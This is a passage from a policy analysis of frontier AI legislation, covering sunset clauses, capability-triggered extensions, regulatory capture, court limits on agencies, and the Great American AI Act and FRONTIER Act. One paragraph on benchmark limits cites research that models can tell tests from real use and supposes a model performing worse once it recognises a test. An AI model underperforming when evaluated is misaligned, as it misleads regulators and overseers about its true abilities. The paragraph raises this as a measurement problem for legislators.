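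ARI shares this fear with Kevin Frazier and others who favor expiry dates, but its remedy is to let a federal agency change which models and developers the law covers, what safety frameworks must contain, and which incidents companies must report. ARI also faults SB 53 for having no systematic check that companies keep their promises, no minimum standards and no emergency powers. Illinois has since enacted an audit requirement, which addresses the first complaint.

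A mandatory review is more useful when the reviewer can act on the result. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Under ARI's proposal, an agency that found a definition out of date could change it directly, and the existing duties would continue in the meantime.

Even then, a regulator can only change what the legislature has left open. The European Commission can move the compute threshold in the EU AI Act, but only new legislation could make the act's rules for general-purpose AI apply to companies as a whole instead of to individual models. Winter and Bullock say regulating individual models has already caused confusion, because it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one with its own obligations.

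### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock would delay the strictest rules and prepare for them now. They call this strategy "radical optionality", meaning that governments should keep as many choices open as possible. They reason from four assumptions:

- AI could transform society within ten years, on the scale of the industrial revolution.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them.
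- Their military uses will make some government oversight unavoidable.
- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

Governments should therefore avoid heavy regulation for now while they gather information and hire experts. Winter and Bullock support published safety plans, confidential reports to a federal agency, audits and whistleblower protections. They want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, a permanent legal basis and more money. They also suggest a reserve corps of private experts the government could call on in an emergency.

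The proposal is radical mainly because of how much they would spend on it. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of helping to manage such a large change would justify a measure's cost. A legislator who doubts that AI will transform society soon has little reason to accept this argument.

Winter and Bullock agree with supporters of expiry dates that governments predict technology badly and that regulations are hard to change. But their fourth assumption is a reason against letting information duties expire quickly. An agency needs years to recruit specialists and set up secure ways to handle company secrets. A law with the 18-month limit in Frazier's draft might end before the agency was ready to use the information it received. Experts might also hesitate to leave well-paid jobs for an office that could soon lose its purpose.

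ARI wants federal experts to have legal powers to respond when a catastrophe is imminent, but Winter and Bullock deliberately leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could turn them against its critics. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they say the government appeared to be using wartime powers to punish the company for lawful positions it had taken in a contract negotiation. People who want a frontier law's reporting duties to last may therefore still favor an expiry date for its emergency powers.

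### When regulators fall short

A permanent law does not guarantee a capable regulator. Private AI companies can pay orders of magnitude more than governments do, according to Winter and Bullock, and both the United States and the European Union struggle to fill important AI jobs. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much money as its American counterpart gets, and Winter and Bullock consider even that far too little. If a legislature passes broad principles but doesn't pay for people who can judge a safety case, companies will decide for themselves what counts as safe. Legislative inaction can weaken a permanent law too, though the duties remain and a later government can start enforcing them.

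Regulators may also come to favor the companies they supervise, a problem known as regulatory capture. The risk is high in frontier AI because much of the expertise is inside the industry. Schuett and colleagues say regulators must work closely with developers to learn from them, which also gives developers many chances to influence the rules. They want regulators to build their own expertise, and they want independent bodies to check the companies as well. Anderljung and colleagues would seek detailed advice from universities and civil society before the rules take effect.

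Regulators do not always act quickly when they have the power to. In Frazier's trucking example, officials could have changed the warning-triangle rule themselves but had not. An expiry date at least forces a decision by a certain day, while an agency can leave a rule alone indefinitely. A statute could require the agency to review its thresholds every year and publish its reasons for keeping or changing them, which companies and safety groups could then challenge.

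Flexible rules can also disappear quickly. The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act and followed from an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the government eventually abandoned the proposal. Neither step required a vote in Congress. A regulator could also use its power to raise thresholds as technology changes to set them so high that the law covers nobody. To prevent this, legislators could set the basic duties in the statute and limit how far the agency may narrow them.

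American courts are a further obstacle. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, rather than accept an agency's reasonable reading as they had for forty years. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term. Judges then check whether the agency stayed within its power and explained its decision properly.

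The wording of a frontier law would therefore matter a great deal. Suppose Congress regulated "frontier models" without saying who defines them, and an agency applied the term to a system made of many smaller models. A developer could sue, and the court would not have to defer to the agency's view. The agency's definition would be easier to defend if the act expressly told it to define frontier models and update the definition every year. Congress can also leave an agency some discretion by using words such as "reasonable", so a broad safety principle might survive a legal challenge, but a judge would decide how much discretion it gave.

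Courts also expect clear authority from Congress when an agency claims power over questions of major economic and political importance. The narrow powers on ARI's list therefore look more likely to survive a court challenge than a general power to make frontier AI safe. Winter and Bullock likewise recommend limiting what Congress delegates and keeping agencies under elected officials' supervision. *Loper Bright* governs how federal courts review federal agencies, but state courts follow their own rules, so a regulator in New York or California might have either more or less freedom to update a frontier law than a federal one.

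## The case for tying expiry to AI capabilities

A fixed expiry date takes no account of how dangerous AI has become. Legislators could instead tie a law's expiry to what AI systems can do. They would describe a dangerous ability in the statute, and the law would continue if any model had that ability and lapse if none did. They would still have to decide how much danger justifies the law, but not guess when the danger will arrive.

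Such a law could also survive the deadlock described earlier, in which both houses wanted to keep the audits but could not agree on a text. The testing body's finding that a model could carry out a damaging cyberattack would have kept the audits going.

Few proposals explicitly tie a law's expiry to AI capabilities. Most people who recommend capability triggers want them to start duties, not to end or extend a law. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, the law professor Skladany urges legislators to pass laws now that take effect only if AI reaches stated milestones. He argues that legislators who act too early may discourage discoveries, while those who wait may face bigger problems and new billionaires ready to capture regulators. Companies would also know in advance which rules will apply as their models improve.

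Some companies already make voluntary promises of this kind. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes how a company or regulator can name a "tripwire capability", such as the ability to coach an attacker through making a weapon of mass destruction. If a model has that ability, the company may release it only in ways that reliably prevent users from getting such help. Skladany considers these promises insufficient because they don't bind every company, carry no penalties and let each company decide what is safe enough.

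The proposal in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) comes closer to an expiring law, because AI companies would face stricter requirements when capabilities surged and lighter ones in calmer periods. It borrows from international banking rules, under which regulators can make banks hold more capital when lending grows quickly. But the lighter requirements would still be in force, unlike those of an expired law.

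### Five designs

The table lists five ways to tie a law's duration or duties to AI capabilities. Three were constructed by combining ideas from existing proposals, and nobody appears to have put them into a bill.

| Design | What officials assess | Who decides | Legal consequence | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional expiry (constructed) | Whether every frontier model has stayed below a threshold | A public testing body | The law lapses on its date if all have stayed below | The law continues |
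| Automatic extension (constructed) | Whether any frontier model has crossed the threshold | A public testing body | The law continues past its date | The law lapses |
| Sunrise clause (proposed; the EU has a version) | Whether a model has crossed the threshold | A regulator | Duties begin | Duties do not begin, unless the law presumes that the model has crossed |
| Conditional preemption (constructed) | Whether any model has crossed the threshold | A federal agency | States can enforce their own laws again | States remain blocked |
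| Early review (proposed in general terms) | Whether a new ability has made earlier conclusions doubtful | A regulator or auditor | Officials must review the rules ahead of schedule | The law stays in force |

Conditional expiry and automatic extension can use the same date, threshold and testing body, but if the body does nothing, the law stays in force under conditional expiry and lapses under automatic extension. They also require different kinds of proof. One successful attack in a realistic test shows that a model can carry out such an attack, but a hundred failures don't show that it can't, because a better test or a more skillful user might succeed. A careful testing body would rarely certify that every frontier model had stayed below the threshold, so a law with conditional expiry might be close to permanent.

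Some duties in the EU's AI Act already start when a model reaches a threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that Article 51 covers models with "high-impact capabilities", including those that the European Commission decides have them. The act also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, so the duties can start even if the Commission never tests the model. The developer can rebut this presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

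A legislature could use this presumption in an expiring law. The audits in the example would continue after 2030 if any company had trained a model with more than a stated amount of computation, unless the agency found that no such model had the dangerous ability. An earlier American proposal, a model bill from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, also used computation as a stand-in for capability. The bill sorted AI systems by the risk from their capabilities and, according to thezvi's *RTFB*, would initially have treated a system as low-concern if its final training run took fewer than 10^24 operations.

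Computation is an especially poor measure of what reasoning models can do, because part of their ability comes from work done after the main stage of training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warns that the European threshold may miss these models unless regulators interpret very broadly the act's phrase about cumulative training computation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests a trigger based on the company instead of the model. This would be easier to apply, but it would not show whether AI had become dangerous enough to justify keeping a law.

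The sunrise clauses that Frazier recommends depend on the regulator's readiness instead. He points to the California Privacy Protection Agency, which missed statutory deadlines for writing its rules. A court then delayed their enforcement. However, if a frontier law took effect only once there was both a dangerous model and a ready agency, the model might arrive while the agency was still recruiting, and its developer would have no duties under the law in the meantime.

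Conditional preemption would let states act again before a fixed federal block would have expired. The three-year block mentioned earlier comes from the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, which *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) analyzes. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, objected to a three-year block, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). With a capability trigger, the block might end after eight months if a model crossed the threshold then.

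But companies would then face several sets of state rules just as a serious danger appeared, when a single federal response might work better. A federal agency that disliked state regulation could also keep the block in place by declining to make a finding. Legislators could reduce this risk by letting state attorneys general demand a decision within a set time.

An early review is the design that best tolerates bad measurements, because an error causes only an unnecessary or late review. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends linking reviews to risk and capability thresholds, though without an expiry date. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would create federal oversight of frontier developers, applies a similar idea to company safeguards. If new AI abilities convinced a government-licensed auditor that its earlier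 favorable assessment no longer held, the auditor would have to report this within seven days. A legislature could require similarly prompt reports on the law itself, but could not make later legislators agree on what to change.

### Testing an audit law against GPT-6 Astra

Suppose the hypothetical audit law had begun four years earlier, with its audit requirement due to end on December 31, 2026. The requirement would continue if a federal agency found before then that any deployed model met a stated cyber threshold.

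The statute can use OpenAI's own threshold. Under the 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was at this level (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). On September 1 it named Astra its first Critical model (*Path to Astra*, 2026), and two days later it began giving selected customers access. The condition in the invented law might seem to have been met almost four months early.

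But OpenAI set the threshold and decided that its own model had crossed it, while the law requires a finding by the agency. The agency could rely on OpenAI's tests if the company shared them, but it would still have to decide which version of Astra to judge. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. The public version might fall below the threshold even if the model without its safeguards was above it.

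The phrase "any deployed model" leaves unclear which version of a model the agency should test. If legislators are mainly worried about what ordinary customers can do, the agency should test the public version. If they are worried about thieves stealing the model's weights, it should test the model without safeguards, because thieves could try to remove them.

The agency would also need to know how certain it had to be before extending the audits. It might have extended them in August if the law required only that the ability could not be ruled out, but it might have needed months of further tests if the law required proof. A company can reasonably take precautions before it is sure, and legislators could let an agency extend a fairly cheap duty on the same basis. But the statute would have to allow this, or a developer could argue in court that a suspicion was not a finding.

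Letting OpenAI's designation extend the law automatically would be quicker, but it would give the company a reason to choose a lower rating or delay its decision. It would also let one company's judgment trigger audits for all its competitors. Companies also use different thresholds. According to *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Meta's framework required every ability needed for a harmful scenario to be present before the company added safeguards, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might add them when only some were present. Companies could therefore rate similar models differently.

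If the agency makes the finding by December, every large developer must continue its audits, including those whose models have no such ability. If the extension has no end date, the law becomes permanent, because companies are unlikely to make their models less capable. Legislators could instead require a new finding every three years. They could also define the threshold by whether a model can break through the current defenses of important systems. Better defenses might then bring models back below the threshold.

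Evidence that a model is dangerous supports having some safeguard, but perhaps not these audits, because it doesn't show that they work. Some people want expiry dates so that a renewal vote will make legislators correct early mistakes, and extending the audits without a vote would remove that pressure. To preserve it, a law could extend the audits for a year after a finding and require a vote on anything longer.

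### Why a test score may not settle the matter

A legislature might try to avoid these judgments by putting a benchmark score in the statute, but a model's score can depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores from the same day, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, on a test of interactive puzzle environments that humans can solve. The scores differed because ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that runs the test, used two harnesses. The one with the higher score had features designed by OpenAI to manage the information the model was working with.

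If a law set the threshold at 80 percent, one of Astra's scores would have been below it and the other above. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models from different companies. But the higher score might be more useful to an agency assessing danger, because an attacker would use whatever software made the model work best. The puzzles do not measure the ability to do harm, but scores on a cyber test could also depend on the software used with the model.

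Benchmarks can also become obsolete before a law expires. When Epoch AI, a research organization, launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. By September 2026 Astra had scored 97.6 percent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). That was about 14 months after the launch, so a three-year law that named the test at its launch would have had about 22 months left.

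Epoch had also corrected the test by then. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and cut the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. If a law had referred to the original test, lawyers could have argued over whether a score on the new version counted. Saturation is a serious problem when a law requires repeated findings, because the test can no longer distinguish a model that just passes from a much more capable one. It matters less when crossing the threshold once extends the law permanently.

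Models may also behave differently if they recognize a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model did much better than chance, though not as well as the human baseline. This does not show that models hide their abilities, but if a model performed worse when it recognized a test, the agency would underestimate its abilities, and a law with automatic extension might lapse by mistake.

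Companies may try to stay below a threshold. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* notes that banking regulators had this problem with fixed thresholds, and argues that companies would find it harder to time releases around a moving one. Under the invented law, a developer could finish a dangerous model in November but wait to deploy it until January, after the audits had ended. Legislators could close this gap by covering models that companies have trained but not released, provided the agency had a right to learn about them.

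*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) distinguishes a threshold that a regulator updates from one that moves by formula, such as a tenth of the computation used to train the largest existing model. Such a formula might help decide which companies must obey a law, but it would be useless for deciding when the law should end, because the largest model would always be above the threshold.

As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computation, so a regulator may have to lower a compute threshold to keep covering models with that ability. *Training Compute Thresholds* also gives reasons to raise one, for example if research shows that models are less risky than regulators feared. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the responsible official raise its threshold but not lower it, so if smaller models gained a dangerous ability, Congress would have to pass another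 law to cover them.

Test designers can fix some of these problems, but they cannot remove the need for judgment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what should attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. A statute could name the ability, let an agency choose the tests, and require it to publish its methods and explain any change. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that court rulings such as *Loper Bright* could slow those changes.

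### Who decides, and what happens without a decision

Developers can test their models before anyone else. The FRONTIER Act, like the state laws, leaves them to identify the risk thresholds in their own frameworks. A draft statute by Dean Ball similarly has each developer define, in its own policy, capability thresholds and criteria for pausing training or deployment. This can work when a company is managing its own models, but it works less well when the result determines whether a law still binds everyone.

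Outside auditors have mixed incentives. Bullock worries that auditors in Illinois will compete to cause the least trouble for the companies that pay them, which could discourage them from reporting a dangerous ability. But if such a report extended a requirement to hire auditors, they would also profit from making it. It is safer to leave the decision to a public body that neither sells audits nor depends on AI companies for money.

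To make a finding about AI capabilities, a government agency would need access to the models and people able to test them. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to develop a classified benchmarking process to identify the frontier models covered by a federal review program. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) explains that the program asks companies to submit models voluntarily. A secret test is harder for developers to prepare for, but its findings are also harder for legislators and the public to check. If submission is voluntary, a company can prevent a finding by not submitting its model.

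The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommends that legislators name a competent official to update a law and that they limit what the official can change. A capability trigger needs similar care because the official's decision could extend duties for a whole industry.

A developer that had to continue its audits could normally challenge the agency's finding in federal court, arguing, for example, that the tests were unsound or that the agency had misread the word "deployed". If the agency made no finding and the law lapsed, safety groups would be the most likely to object, but they might not be able to sue. Federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own, and a somewhat higher risk of a future catastrophe may not qualify.

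Someone who can sue may still gain little from the case. The federal Administrative Procedure Act lets judges compel an agency to take action it has unlawfully withheld. This helps if the statute requires the agency to decide by October 1, but probably not if it only allows the agency to make a finding. A judge can usually order the agency to decide but not dictate what it decides, and the law might expire before the case is over.

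The statute should therefore specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. For a modest duty such as a yearly audit, it could extend the requirement for six months and make the agency explain the delay to legislators. Officials could then not end the requirement through neglect, and because the extension is short, neglect would not keep it in force indefinitely either. An order that stops a company from using its model is much more burdensome, so the case for ending it when officials fail to act is stronger.

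### Emergency orders that need new evidence

The FRONTIER Act would take that approach with emergency orders. Section 8 would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has four main steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lapses within 45 days.
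2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and has the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. To issue a final order, the Secretary must make a written finding that gives its factual basis. The final order lapses after 90 days.
4. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time. Each renewal requires a new finding, made before the order lapses and based on the facts at that time.

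Under this procedure, the Secretary rather than the legislature decides on renewal, and the bill sets no expiry date for the power to issue orders. Still, the procedure is a useful draft of how to base a restriction's renewal on evidence, since the Secretary cannot keep a model off the market for a year solely because it was dangerous at the start.

The finding is about risk, so it covers more than the model's abilities. An order can apply only while particular safeguards are missing, which partly avoids the difficulty of deciding which version of a model to test. If the Secretary has published relevant assessment methods, officials must apply them before the Secretary makes the finding. The developer can then learn in advance how officials will judge its model, but the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any methods.

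The Secretary must also rescind an order early once the developer has met the order's criteria, or if lifting it would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can request rescission and must get an answer within 14 days. Each renewal counts as a new final order, so the developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. The court can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but generally can't review a provisional order before there is a final one.

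The deadlines could be tight. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on January 1. On January 11 the developer requests a hearing, and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, until February 10. The provisional order lapses on February 15, so officials have five days to finish a written finding that can survive a court challenge and issue a final order.

If officials accidentally let a final order lapse while the danger is unchanged, the bill appears to give the Secretary no way to restore it. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order on substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different. A short grace period for renewals would solve this without allowing indefinite restrictions.

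Events in June 2026 show why a regular procedure might also help companies. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant removing it from public use. Bullock criticizes the government for improvising with powers that Congress had not designed for AI and for giving the company no due process. The department withdrew the controls at the end of the month but, according to Lau and colleagues, reserved the right to reconsider. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, emergency orders would be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

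These provisions may change. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, outlined a revised version on November 19 but had not released its full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

A legislature applying the same method to audits would need longer periods, because auditors could barely start work in 90 days. Requiring a new finding every two or three years would work better. Officials would still have to justify the audit duty with current evidence, but they would not have to rush through several findings during a single audit.

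### Constitutional limits

American legislatures have long passed laws whose effect depends on an official's finding. In *The Brig Aurora* (1813), the Supreme Court upheld a law that revived expired trade restrictions once the president declared that a stated condition had been met. The Court saw no reason why Congress could not revive a law conditionally. A capability trigger that extends or restores an expiring AI law would work in a similar way.

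Congress must still make the basic policy choice. In *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court allowed the president to adjust tariffs to equalize production costs at home and abroad because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court applied the same test and upheld a fund that subsidizes communications services, because Congress had made clear what policy the agency should pursue and where its power ended.

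A law would probably pass this test if it continued audits when an agency found that a model could carry out a defined kind of cyberattack. A law that let an agency extend any AI rule whenever it considered the technology dangerous would be more vulnerable. A law that tied all developers' duties to OpenAI's "Critical" rating would also be more vulnerable, because a private company would then decide whether its competitors had to obey the law. In *Consumers' Research*, a private company helped calculate the payments into the fund, but the Court stressed that the federal agency kept control of the decision. An AI agency could likewise use a developer's tests as evidence, as long as it made the finding itself. State legislatures would have to follow their states' constitutions, and some state courts are stricter about what a legislature may leave to officials.

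## What companies, safety groups and lawmakers have asked for

A federal frontier AI law can contain two expiry dates, one for the duties it places on developers and one for its block on state laws, known as preemption. Most of the argument over the recent bills in Congress has been about when preemption should end. A safety group may want preemption to end soon but the federal duties to be permanent, so readers can't infer its position on one date from its position on the other.

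### Two expiry dates in one law

Suppose Congress passes a law that imposes duties and preempts state laws, then passes nothing more before a deadline. The table shows what applies the next day if California, New York and Illinois still have their own laws.

| | Preemption expires | Preemption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Federal duties expire | No federal duties. States can enforce their blocked laws again. | No federal duties. State laws stay blocked. |
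| Federal duties are permanent | Federal duties continue. States can enforce their blocked laws as well. | Federal duties continue. State laws stay blocked. |

In the left-hand column, states could enforce their laws again because preemption stops a state from enforcing a law but does not repeal it. The Supreme Court applied this principle to state insolvency laws in *Tua v. Carriere* (1886). A federal bankruptcy act had suspended those laws, and they applied again when Congress repealed the act, without new votes in the states. A law that a state passed while preemption was in force would be a harder case, especially if Congress had barred states from adopting such laws as well as enforcing them.

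The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act falls in the top left cell, and the FRONTIER Act, which the same sponsors introduced seven weeks later, falls in the bottom right. Congress could still end up in the top right by accident, leaving developers with no frontier safety duties under federal or state law. If duties and preemption have separate expiry clauses, a later Congress might renew the preemption but fail to agree on the duties. A drafter could prevent this by making preemption last only while the federal duties are in force.

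### The ten-year freeze of 2025

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill. The proposal included no federal safety duties, so frontier developers would have faced few AI-specific rules during those ten years.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay for *The New York Times* that June that a ten-year ban was too blunt because AI might change the world fundamentally within two years. He also warned that the ban would leave states unable to act, with no national policy in their place. Supporters of expiry dates make a similar argument about early rules, but Amodei applied it to a ban on rules. If legislators can't foresee what AI will do in 2027, they have little basis for restricting the states until 2035.

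A shorter freeze also failed. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz briefly agreed on five years, but Blackburn withdrew her support and forced a vote on the provision, which the Senate removed 99–1. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) attributes the defeat to worker and consumer advocates, who argued that preemption would strip states of tools they were already using. That objection applies to a freeze of any length, at least while Congress offers nothing to replace those tools.

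The administration then tried to discourage state laws without a vote in Congress. In December 2025, an executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. By June 2026, the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast. An executive order lasts until a president revokes it or a court stops it, so states and companies could not know how long the pressure would continue.

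### The Great American AI Act: three years for both

On June 4, 2026, Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text published for comment before formal introduction. Its first title would bar states from regulating how companies develop AI models and, in exchange, give developers federal duties based heavily on the state laws.

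Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and hire federally licensed auditors. Twice a year, the auditors would check whether the company was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The second check goes further than the Illinois audit, which covers only compliance.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that both halves of the trade, the transparency and audit duties and the preemption, would have expired after three years. Broadband Breakfast reports the same and adds that Congress could have renewed them. However, the section-by-section summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that the preemption would expire but doesn't say that the duties would. Anyone who relied on the summary would have thought the duties were permanent, which may be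 one reason the public reaction concentrated on preemption.

Some provisions would have stayed in force after the deadline. DLA Piper does not list the draft's whistleblower protection among the expiring sections. But this protection covers people who report violations of federal AI law, so employees would have had far fewer violations to report once the transparency and audit duties had lapsed.

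The draft would also have ended the powers of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. CAISI was to issue and revoke the auditors' licenses, so Congress would have had to renew both the audit duty and CAISI's powers to keep the audits going.

CAISI's funding might have run out slightly before developers' duties expired. The draft authorized $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, compared with a current appropriation of $15 million. If the draft had become law on January 1, 2027, the duties would have lasted until the end of 2029, three months after the last authorized fiscal year ended on September 30. CAISI could have charged fees to auditors and large developers, which might have covered the gap.

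Trahan says in her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* that the three-year limit on the preemption would force Congress to stay engaged and to take account of court cases and changes in the technology. In the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, also said the limit would keep Congress engaged. The same reasoning would apply to the duties, but neither legislator used it in these documents to defend an expiry date for them.

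In an op-ed quoted in Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, Obernolte and Trahan also wrote that the framework must be "durable enough to survive changes in Congress, administrations, and political priorities". This is hard to reconcile with a three-year term. If Congress had passed the draft in December 2026, a new president and a House elected in 2028 would have had to renew it by December 2029. A permanent law could remain in force after such a change without another vote.

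The draft would have let the Secretary of Commerce set minimum standards and update important definitions by rule, according to the Office of Lori Trahan. For three years, a regulator could therefore have corrected details without waiting for renewal, much as opponents of expiry dates recommend. Congress would then have had to decide whether to keep the whole arrangement.

The shorter preemption was also a concession. Broadband Breakfast describes the three-year limit, along with the new duties, as an attempt to make the trade politically workable after the ten-year freeze had failed. By Gersen's arithmetic, with a discount factor of 0.9, a block that does its opponents one unit of harm a year does them 6.51 units over ten years and 2.71 over three, or about 42 percent as much. The concession is worth less to opponents who expect Congress to keep extending the block.

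The draft's three-year preemption might not have lasted long enough for anyone to find out which state laws it blocked. The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models and left states free to regulate deployment and use. But companies keep changing their models after release, for example by fine-tuning them or building them into other products. In *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, American Action Forum therefore doubts that officials could easily tell where development ends. If a developer challenged a state law in 2027, the appeals might still be going on when the preemption expired.

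### The FRONTIER Act: no expiry date for duties or preemption

The sponsors then divided the draft into separate bills. As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena. The provisions on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on July 23, 2026. It sorts developers into three tiers, with revenue and spending measured over the preceding three years:

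- Any company that has trained a frontier model must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, must also register with the government, publish and follow a safety framework, and commission a yearly audit of whether it complies.
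- A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also hire a licensed organization to report at least every six months on whether its safeguards are adequate.

The bill treats safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Most violations can bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general who choose to receive the reports can also sue, so states could still help enforce the federal rules even though they could not enforce their own.

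The text from the U.S. House of Representatives has no expiry date for any of these duties or for the preemption. Only emergency orders would lapse. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would instead keep the rules up to date. The Under Secretary would issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year, and the coverage thresholds every two years. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an auditing organization's license if new technology made its methods obsolete.

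Obernolte and Trahan moved from a temporary law to a permanent one that a regulator can partly update. They did not explain why, and neither *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026) nor the summary from Trahan's office mentions the change. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supported both versions, said comments from researchers, experts and civil society groups had improved the bill, but did not connect this to the expiry date.

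One guess at the reason is that the sponsors presented the July bill as a uniform national standard and as clear "rules of the road" for developers. Companies would gain less from planning around such a standard if three different state laws might return in 2029. Another guess is that the sponsors found permanent preemption easier to defend once they had narrowed it.

The July bill is much narrower than the June draft, which would have blocked state laws on the development of any AI model. It covers what developers disclose, who audits them and which incidents they report, in each case only for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the provision is aimed at the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

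A different California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office had listed it among the laws that the June draft would preempt, but it would probably survive the July bill because it is not about catastrophic risk. State whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since they are not among the three subjects. The sponsors therefore narrowed the preemption but made it permanent, so a state legislator could reasonably prefer either version.

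Some confusion between the June draft and the July bill persisted. In September, Saxena wrote about the three-year preemption in an article that also covered the FRONTIER Act, but that limit is in the draft, not the bill.

### When the duties and the preemption begin

The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, but its starting dates could temporarily create the situation in the top right cell. The bill does not delay the preemption, which would presumably apply from the day of enactment, while several of the federal duties would begin later.

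For example, if the bill became law on January 1, 2027, states could no longer enforce their frontier laws from that day. The Under Secretary would have until June 30 to set up the system for companies to report incidents. Large developers would have until January 1, 2028 to publish a federal safety framework and arrange their first audit.

The six-monthly assessments for very large developers would start later still, because a sunrise clause delays the duty until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an organization able to take on a client. If that happened on January 1, 2028, the developers would have until January 1, 2029 to hire a licensed organization.

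A developer with a framework under California's law might well keep it during 2027. But unless another law applied, no government could penalize the company for ignoring the framework until the federal duty began. The sponsors could avoid this gap by letting states enforce each of their rules until the corresponding federal rule took effect.

The timetable also shows why a three-year term would have been short for such a system. With the same dates, the June draft's limit would have ended the whole law at the start of 2030. The assessments would have been compulsory for only one year and might have produced only two reports from each organization. Congress would have had to judge the assessments before those reports were finished, or let them lapse.

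### A federal minimum instead of a single standard

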